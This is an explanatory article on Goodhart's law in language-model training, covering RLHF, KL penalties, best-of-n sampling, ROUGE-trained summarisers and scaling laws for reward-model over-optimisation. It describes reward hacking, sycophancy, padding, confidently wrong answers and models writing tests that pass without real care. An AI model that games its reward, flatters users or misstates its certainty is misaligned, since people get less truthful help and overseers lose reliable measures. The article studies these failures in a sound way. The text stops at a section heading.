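# Goodhart's law in AI training: how proxy metrics produce verbose, sycophantic and confidently wrong answers

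## Goodhart's law and how language models are trained

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on education, medicine and management have since adopted the term, and machine learning researchers use it for a practical problem in training systems like ChatGPT.

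A language model is a program that takes a piece of text (the prompt) and assigns probabilities to possible responses. Its developers want responses that are true and useful, but they cannot measure this goal directly. Instead, they use a proxy, such as how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote, or which of two answers a rater preferred. Training adjusts the model to increase the proxy, in the hope that its responses also become truer and more useful.

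### From monetary targets to degree results

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many of them adopted targets for the money supply. There are several ways to count money, and each country picked the count that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have weakened them somewhat anyway. But the breakdowns looked worst for the counts that countries had chosen as targets. Britain had changed its system in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

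At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law: a regularity that people have observed in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By his own account, it was a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. McIntyre (2000) cites an encyclopaedia's explanation that the law holds in the monetary case because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If one kind of deposit is restricted, banks will sell their customers something else that does the same job.

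The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: once a measure becomes a target, "it ceases to be a good measure". People often misattribute the sentence to Goodhart. Strathern cited Keith Hoskin, who had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in a 1996 book chapter on the history of accountability. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for identifying good students the more everybody expects to get one.

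Attributions of the sentence still vary. Lambert credits Hoskin in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chatbots, while FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits Strathern. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sensibly credit Hoskin with reformulating the law and Strathern with popularising it.

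The 1975 wording is more useful for machine learning because it describes the breakdown of a correlation between the measure and something else. The measure itself can remain an accurate count of whatever it counts.

### The proxy as goal plus error

Write $G$ for how good a response really is and $M$ for its score on the proxy. Then

$$M = G + \text{error}.$$

An optimiser is anything that picks responses for high $M$. A response can have a high $M$ because it is good or because the error happens to favour it. The optimiser selects for both quality and favourable error because it uses only their sum.

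Here are five invented responses to one factual question.

| Response | $G$ | Error | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short, admits one uncertainty | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| B: correct, with a useful example | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C: mostly correct, long, very sure of itself | 7 | +3 | 10 |
| D: vague | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| E: wrong and curt | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The errors sum to zero, so the proxy has no overall bias, and the average response has $M = 6$ and $G = 6$. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models optimisation pressure as a threshold that keeps only responses scoring at least $c$. With $c = 7$, responses A, B and C remain, and their average $G$ is 8. Raising $c$ to 8 removes A and lowers the average $G$ to 7.5. At $c = 10$ only C remains, with a score of 10 and a true value of 7. The average score rises at every step, but the average $G$ falls after the first.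 Pushing a proxy past the point where the goal starts to fall is called over-optimisation.

These numbers are rigged to produce a fall, and a fall does not always happen. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the case where goal and error both follow bell curves. If the two are independent, centred on zero, and the goal varies more than the error, then for high thresholds $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\, m.$$

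If the goal has three times the variance of the error, each extra point of score comes with about three quarters of a point of real quality, however hard one selects. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the selected responses still shrinks towards zero, so the score gets worse at telling one excellent response from another. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant correctly hold that some divergence between an inexact metric and its goal is unavoidable, but here it only means that quality rises more slowly than the score. For quality to decline, the error has to be worse behaved, for instance by having a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are far more common than a bell curve allows.

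Some errors in a proxy are harmless. A proxy that scored every response exactly three points too high would still rank them correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a proxy as misspecified only when it ranks responses in a different order than the goal does. The errors in the table matter because they put C above A.

Real errors are rarely random noise. Often the proxy leaves out a feature that matters, which makes it easier to explain why the goal falls. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, where value is $x + y$, subject to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither quantity can go below zero. The best possible point has $x = y \approx 3.32$, for a value of about 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only $x$ drives $y$ down to zero to make room for more $x$, and ends at $x \approx 4.25$, which is also the total value. That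 is a loss for someone who began at $(3, 3)$, with a value of 6, but a slight gain for someone who began at $(2, 2)$, with a value of 4. So the damage depends on how good things were beforehand and on how far the neglected feature can fall. In a chatbot's answer, the constraint might be the reader's patience, since using more words for warmth leaves fewer for caveats.

### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

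The bell-curve case shows regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. If an automatic scorer misjudges answers at random and a developer keeps the top-scoring answer out of a hundred, that answer is probably good, but its score probably overstates how good it is.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favors cases so extreme that the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose raters only compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones usually contained more information. A scorer fitted to their choices may well have learned to score longer answers higher, with no data on answers of 3,000 words. Training can then lead the model to write answers that long. Lambert mentions a stranger case, in which a model repeats rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because a quirk of the scorer's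 training gave them high scores.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades changes the metric without teaching students anything. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from programming. Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended, tend to accompany correct code because careful programmers write them, but a language model can produce passing tests without taking the same care.

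*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained for legal reasoning on a proxy built from surface features of legal writing, such as citations and legalese. All the features shifted as intended. Over roughly 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward hovered around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Adding citations does not make an argument good, even though good lawyers cite cases. The optimisation here was more wasted than harmful, since the true reward stayed flat.

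The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. In the usual example, colonial India supposedly had a bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. With language models, a lab might pay raters for each comparison. A rater could then earn more by picking whichever answer looks more thorough without reading either, and the lab would train on those choices.

A model's behaviour can usually be explained without putting the model itself in this last category, as a cheat that has found its examiner's weak spot. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an optimiser need not represent the scorer's weakness. Preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to turn a rare error into a common one. The result is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal.

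### How developers train a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but is not quite an assistant. Lambert's textbook, also known as the RLHF Book, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with stray news items, a search query and a remark about the Gregorian calendar.

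The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The prediction task stays the same, but the text now consists only of questions with good answers, so the model learns to respond to a question with an answer.

Then the developers collect preference comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and says which is better. People find this easier than writing an ideal answer or giving a mark out of ten. But a comparison is not yet a score, and the next stage of training needs scores, so the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns every response a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states as

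$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If $y_1$ scores one point higher, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the rater picked and $y_l$ is the other one.

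The reward model predicts which responses raters will choose, so its scores reflect anything that sways them, whether or not it relates to quality. It also gives each response a single number, which forces a single ranking. If raters on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match their preferences.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left to itself this step would chase the score anywhere, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt the policy $\pi$ should maximise

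$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy concentrates on responses the old model would rarely have given. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

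This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substitute it in, and the objective rearranges to $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself: the starting model, with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Actual training only approximates this, but the formula shows where it is heading.

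Take the five responses again, with a starting model that gives each a 20% chance and a reward model whose score is $M$.

| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Chance of C | Average $M$ | Average $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 20% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 37% | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61% | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 84% | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| near 0 | 1.61 | 100% | 10.0 | 7.0 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms.) The average score rises each time the penalty is loosened, but true quality peaks around $\beta = 2$ and then declines. Since $M = G + \text{error}$, the factor $e^{M/\beta}$ equals $e^{G/\beta}$ times $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, so error affects a response's weight just as quality does. At $\beta = 2$, error alone multiplies the weight of response C by about 4.5 and that of A by about 0.37. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of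 whether it moves towards quality or towards error.

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty of this kind is still the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. In addition to RLHF, developers now train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs tests. Teams building reasoning models this way often dropped the KL penalty, Lambert notes, and restraints are now returning in a different form as models use tools on a large scale. A pleasing answer is less likely to sway a program than a human rater, but a test suite is still a proxy because it covers only some of what the developer wants.

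### Best-of-n

One can also optimise against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes $n$ responses to the same prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. The bigger $n$ is, the harder the selection. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out the mathematics in a post on measuring Goodhart's law. The method moves the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of

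$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

provided no two responses tie. To see where this comes from, rank all possible responses by score and let $q$, between 0 and 1, be the share that a given response beats. Taking the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of that response by $nq^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives the formula.

Best-of-4 therefore gives a KL divergence of about 0.64 nats, and best-of-64 about 3.2. Reaching 10 nats, roughly where OpenAI's early summarisation models began to get worse under reinforcement learning, would take $n$ of around 60,000. Best-of-n is therefore a gentle optimiser that takes a lot of compute to run, but it can work well. With WebGPT, an early model that browsed the web to answer questions, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because 64 attempts let the model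 visit many more websites.

### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which people who know some statistics tend to mistake it for. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them but badly on new ones, judged by the same measure. Over-optimisation improves a model's scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score was always an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted.

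Testing a model on fresh prompts with the same reward model will expose overfitting, but it can miss over-optimisation entirely because the scores stay high. To catch over-optimisation, developers need another measure that is closer to the goal, such as new human judgements or a check of the facts.

The two are hard to separate in practice, because a reward model can itself overfit its training comparisons and a policy may then exploit the resulting flaws. Lambert lists this alongside other sources of error, such as reward models that cannot fit human preferences, and considers it an open question which source causes which bad habit. He also calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation. A gap between score and goal does seem unavoidable, but whether quality falls depends on the shape of the error and on when the developer stops training.

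Four pairings of proxy and goal come up again and again with chatbots, and each tends to produce its own kind of bad answer.

| Proxy | Goal it stands in for | Typical bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Engagement | Padding and repetition |
| Approval | Helpfulness | Sycophancy: agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth |
| Confidence | Accuracy | False statements in a tone of certainty |
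| Accuracy score | Reliability | A guess where "I don't know" was the right answer |

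## Summaries trained to match a word-overlap score

Automatic summarisation is the simplest case of a proxy failing to track its goal. Developers want summaries that are accurate, readable and cover what matters. For many years they instead measured how many words a summary shares with a reference, which is a summary a person has already written for the same text. A program can count shared words almost instantly, without anyone having to read the summaries.

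### How ROUGE counts words

The usual count is ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defined the basic version as

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams in the reference that the summary also contains}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}.$$

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

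Suppose a town council has voted down a stadium, and the reference summary is "The council rejected the plan for a new stadium". It has nine words and eight pairs of adjacent words. Here are two invented candidates.

| Candidate summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the plan for a new stadium" (false) | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| "Councillors voted against building a new stadium" (true) | 3/9 = 0.33 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

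The false summary scores much higher on all three. Its one wrong word reverses the meaning, but ROUGE-1 gives "rejected" the same weight as "for". The true summary gets no credit for "voted against" because the reference uses "rejected".

A summary that copied out the entire article would also score well on recall alone, because it would contain most of the reference's words. Researchers therefore often report an F-score, which for ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. The false summary has an F-score of 0.89, and the true one has 0.38.

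Lin knew that word order could cause problems for word-overlap scores. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L improves on this by scoring the first candidate higher, at 0.75, but it still gives 0.5 to the second, which reverses who killed whom.

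Researchers had good reasons to use ROUGE anyway. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference, an annual contest for summarisation systems, would take over 3,000 hours of human effort. ROUGE scores also agreed well with human ratings. For 100-word summaries of single documents in the 2002 contest, every variant Lin tried had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those ratings. The agreement was weaker for summaries of several documents. In the 2001 contest, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.49 when it used a single reference summary.

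But those correlations compared average scores for whole systems (14 in the 2002 single-document task), so they don't show that ROUGE could be used to pick the better of two individual summaries. The judges' coverage scores also measured how much of the reference's content a summary included, which is close to what ROUGE counts, and left out how well the summary read. Most summarisers of the period copied sentences from the source, so readability probably varied less than it would once models wrote their own. These limits mattered little while ROUGE was used only to compare finished systems.

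### Training on ROUGE alone

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE as a training reward. They built a model at Salesforce Research to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles and trained it in three ways, using about 287,000 examples.

The imitation model learned to predict each next word of the human-written summary. The ROUGE-only model started from the imitation model and was trained further with reinforcement learning. For each article, it produced one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most likely next word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was the higher of the two, and less probable if it was the lower. The mixed model combined this reward with the original next-word objective.

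To check whether higher scores meant better summaries, Paulus and colleagues took 100 test articles and had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

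These ROUGE scores are F-scores multiplied by 100. The ROUGE-only model gained 3.6 points on the score it was trained to raise and lost 2.6 points in readability. Relevance also fell, which is more surprising because word overlap is supposed to measure whether a summary captures the important content.

In one example, the article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-only summary opens with two decent sentences and then breaks into fragments, ending "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 50.00, against 41.58 for the imitation model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's. It also says Button "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", though he never started the race. Most of those words matched because the reference had a sentence about Lewis Hamilton finishing ahead of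 Rosberg.

Some algebra shows why a stray "And" can pay. If a summary of $c$ words shares $k$ of them with a reference of $r$ words, its ROUGE-1 F-score is $2k/(r+c)$. Add one more word that has probability $p$ of matching, and the expected score becomes $2(k+p)/(r+c+1)$. This is higher than before whenever

$$p > \frac{k}{r+c},$$

which is half the current score. At a score of 0.41, any word with more than about a 20% chance of matching is worth adding, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. The reference for the Button article does contain an "and", so the last word of the garbled summary earned credit. The reward in training was ROUGE-L, where a match must also fit the reference's word order, but the incentive is much the same. Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward as well, and got summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

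The mixed model beat the imitation model on ROUGE and with the human raters, although its lead with the raters was only about 0.3 points on each scale. The next-word objective kept its summaries close to sentences that a person might write, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF, and with that constraint some extra word overlap seems to have helped. Paulus and colleagues concluded that ROUGE should not be the only thing a developer optimises.

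### Replacing ROUGE with human preferences

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI removed ROUGE from the reward altogether. They used Reddit posts that people had summarized themselves in a one- or two-sentence "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In about 65,000 comparisons, people chose between two summaries of the same post, and the researchers used these choices to train a model by RLHF.

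OpenAI put much of its effort into the comparisons. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters in an earlier OpenAI project often gave high marks to summaries the researchers considered average, so the resulting model was mediocre too. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. It paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to rush.

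The main test was how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) won 61% of these comparisons after training on human feedback. A model with 12 billion parameters won only 43% after supervised training on the Reddit authors' summaries. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, won about 70%.

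Part of that 70% came from length, because the contractors tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the limit. When OpenAI controlled for length, the figure fell to 65%, so most of the advantage over the human summaries remained. Raters also scored the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles above the human references at comparable lengths, even though the model had no further training for those articles. But OpenAI notes that the references in both collections fall short of the best possible summaries, and the contractors gave the model's Reddit summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time.

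Stiennon and colleagues then compared ROUGE with the learned reward model using best-of-$n$, in which one or the other chose from $n$ candidate summaries and people judged the choice. As $n$ grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a clearly lower quality, than those chosen by the reward model. ROUGE did worse despite the advantage of using a human-written summary of the same post, while the reward model uses only the post and the candidate.

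ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. When contractors compared two summaries from the supervised models, they chose the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For two summaries from the feedback-trained model, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. We should expect this of any score based on similarity to a reference. A copy of the reference gets the highest possible ROUGE score, so a summary that improves on the reference loses points for differing from it. By this stage, the models' summaries were usually better than the references.

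These results became the standard argument for learning from human preferences. The best-of-n test used the same selection method and human judging for both scores, so the difference in quality came from the choice of proxy. Summarisation is also a task where people can recognise a good answer but struggle to write a formula for one. A developer who accepted the result for summaries had good reason to try the same method on answers to questions, where word overlap makes even less sense as a measure of quality.

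In the same project, OpenAI also trained several versions of the model with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had the contractors judge the output. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. One post came from a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics and wondered if it was too late. A heavily optimised model summarised it as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then demanded, with some swearing, that somebody change a policy the post never mentions. This is about as unreadable as the Button summary. It is a case of extremal Goodhart, because the reward model was trained on comparisons between fairly normal summaries. Human preferences gave a better proxy than ROUGE because it could be optimised further before it failed.

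### How researchers regard overlap scores now

Both experiments are dated. The Salesforce model was tiny by current standards and needed special machinery to stop it repeating itself, and today's chatbots don't produce broken summaries like "In. . . And." Researchers still compute ROUGE because it takes little computation and lets them compare new results with old ones, but recent papers treat it as an unreliable measure of quality. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that a summary can score high by sharing terms with the reference without having the right meaning, and that a factually correct summary can score lower than another because it uses synonyms. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews studies of how automatic scores relate to human judgement and finds that many report either no correlation or inconsistent results. One of those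 studies, from 2008, found a low correlation between ROUGE and human ratings for summaries of meetings.

It matters a lot whether a score is used to rank systems or individual summaries. *References Matter* (2025) measured how well automatic scores track human ratings of individual summaries and found weak correlations or none. The correlations were lower for summaries by large language models than for those by older systems, in line with the drop to 50% that Stiennon and colleagues saw. On the older systems' output, averaging over each system usually raised the correlations, as did adding more references.

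The type of document also matters. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested 14 automatic metrics on seven datasets. On a standard set of news summaries, ROUGE-L had a Kendall correlation of 0.55 with human judgement, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about 78% of pairs in the same order as people did. On long documents, the overlap scores failed badly. Scores from a language model did better in several tests, reaching 0.76 for fluency on the same news data.

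Developers therefore often use a language model as the judge, but these judges also make errors. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) finds that they favour machine-written summaries over human ones, especially when the two share few n-grams. When the summaries are more alike, the order in which the judge reads them affects the verdict more.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent evidence in favour of overlap in *BLEUBERI*, where they trained models on BLEU, a relative of ROUGE from machine translation. BLEU measures what share of the candidate's n-grams appear in the reference, with a penalty for being too short. On 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, BLEU with five references matched users' preferences 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters matched them about 76% to 78% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer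 matched them 65.1% of the time.

Training on BLEU worked too. Chang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 34.3 across four instruction-following benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on BLEU raised the average to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for a learned reward model. Random rewards gave only 35.3, so running the algorithm does not by itself explain the gain. The BLEU-trained model also made fewer factual errors on two of three question sets and tied on the third. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of answers, one annotator found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. This is decent support, but both annotators co-wrote the paper and ties counted in BLEU's favour.

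Earlier attempts at training on BLEU had produced poor text. Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better training algorithms and better references. The references seem especially important. When a weak model with half a billion parameters wrote them, BLEU's agreement with users dropped to 60.9%, lower than the agreement from choosing the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions may share few words. The optimisation was fairly light, a single pass over 5,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well BLEU would work under the kind of heavier optimisation that made OpenAI's reward model fail.

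## Over-optimising a learned reward model

OpenAI's contractors could see that the gymnastics summary was bad, but judging a few versions of a model does not show exactly where quality peaks or what moves the peak. People would have to judge huge numbers of responses at every stage of training to find out, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

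This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on real human comparisons. Gao and colleagues treated its score as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The optimisation never used the gold score, but the researchers could calculate it for any response and compare it with the proxy score. As they optimised further, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

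### The fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score $R$ follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $b$ sets how strongly the decline offsets that improvement. Both values depend on the combination of proxy and method.

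Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = a/2b = 2.5$, and returns to zero at $d = 5$. A distance of 2.5 is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 6.25$ gives about 1,400 samples. Drawing 60,000 samples instead would use more than 40 times the compute and lower the gold score to about 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take around 200 billion samples, so it is unlikely to happen in practice.

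For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is about 2.7 times larger. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the score peaks at 1.36 at a KL of 7.4 nats, and the gain is gone by about 55 nats. Reinforcement learning can reach that KL much more easily than best-of-n sampling can, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of $n$. They therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation done by different methods.

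They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the formula still held. This is better evidence than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. They acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues also connect the coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with $d$, and the gold score at first rises along a shallower line. They attribute this difference in slope to regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, and most of $b$ to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy writes responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. Normally distributed noise alone could not explain the results, because the gold score would then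 rise indefinitely.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. Under reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every reward model size while $b$ shrank as size increased, so larger reward models gave similar early gains but took longer to fail.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot.

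Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found similar over-optimisation in both. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

They found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows like

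$$\sqrt{\min\big(\mathrm{KL},\ \log(\text{number of comparisons})\big)}.$$

The data limit arises because a set of comparisons carries information only about the responses that appear in it, so the most anyone can do with it is pick the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ random responses beats the average by about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 41%.

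To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. The advice for developers is to increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

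### When quality keeps rising and when it collapses

Whether quality falls depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors and on which responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked through several cases in which the error is independent of true quality.

Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1, and the errors follow a power law, under which doubling the size of an error always makes it rarer by the same factor, say eight. Mild selection on the score works well. But to score 1,000, the best possible response needs an error of 999 and the worst needs an error of 1,000. Under a power law these errors are almost equally common, so selecting for such a high score is close to picking responses at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that as selection gets stronger, expected quality rises at first and then drops back to the average of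 the unselected responses. If the errors follow an exponential distribution instead, expected quality rises to a plateau.

Even for a very good proxy, the safe amount of optimisation depends heavily on how the goal and the error are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for a score that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. If the goal and error both follow bell curves, the score stays informative down to about the top one in 50 billion. If the errors follow a power law and the goal is bounded, they advise against selecting less than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely in that case would take a correlation of 0.99995.

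Majka and El-Mhamdi divide the possible outcomes of ever-harder selection into four cases.

| Case | Correlation between score and goal | The goal itself |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Shrinks to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

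The terms are not quite settled. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the power-law case strong because the correlation turns negative among the top scores. Under the definitions in the table, it is weak because quality falls back to average but no lower. Gao and colleagues' formulas, taken literally, describe the strong case because both go to minus infinity as $d$ grows, but their experiments stopped long before that.

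In practice, a reward model's errors are rarely independent of response quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if both follow bell curves and quality varies more than the error, stronger selection still raises quality without limit, even when the two are correlated. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go to the worst responses, so selection drives quality to its minimum. In this case, quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a response has to be even worse to get an error of a given size.

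El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designers had underestimated how addictive its content is. The designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction across the system's possible settings. Out of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the designers' measure scored 986 on real satisfaction, while the best setting scored 56,539.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

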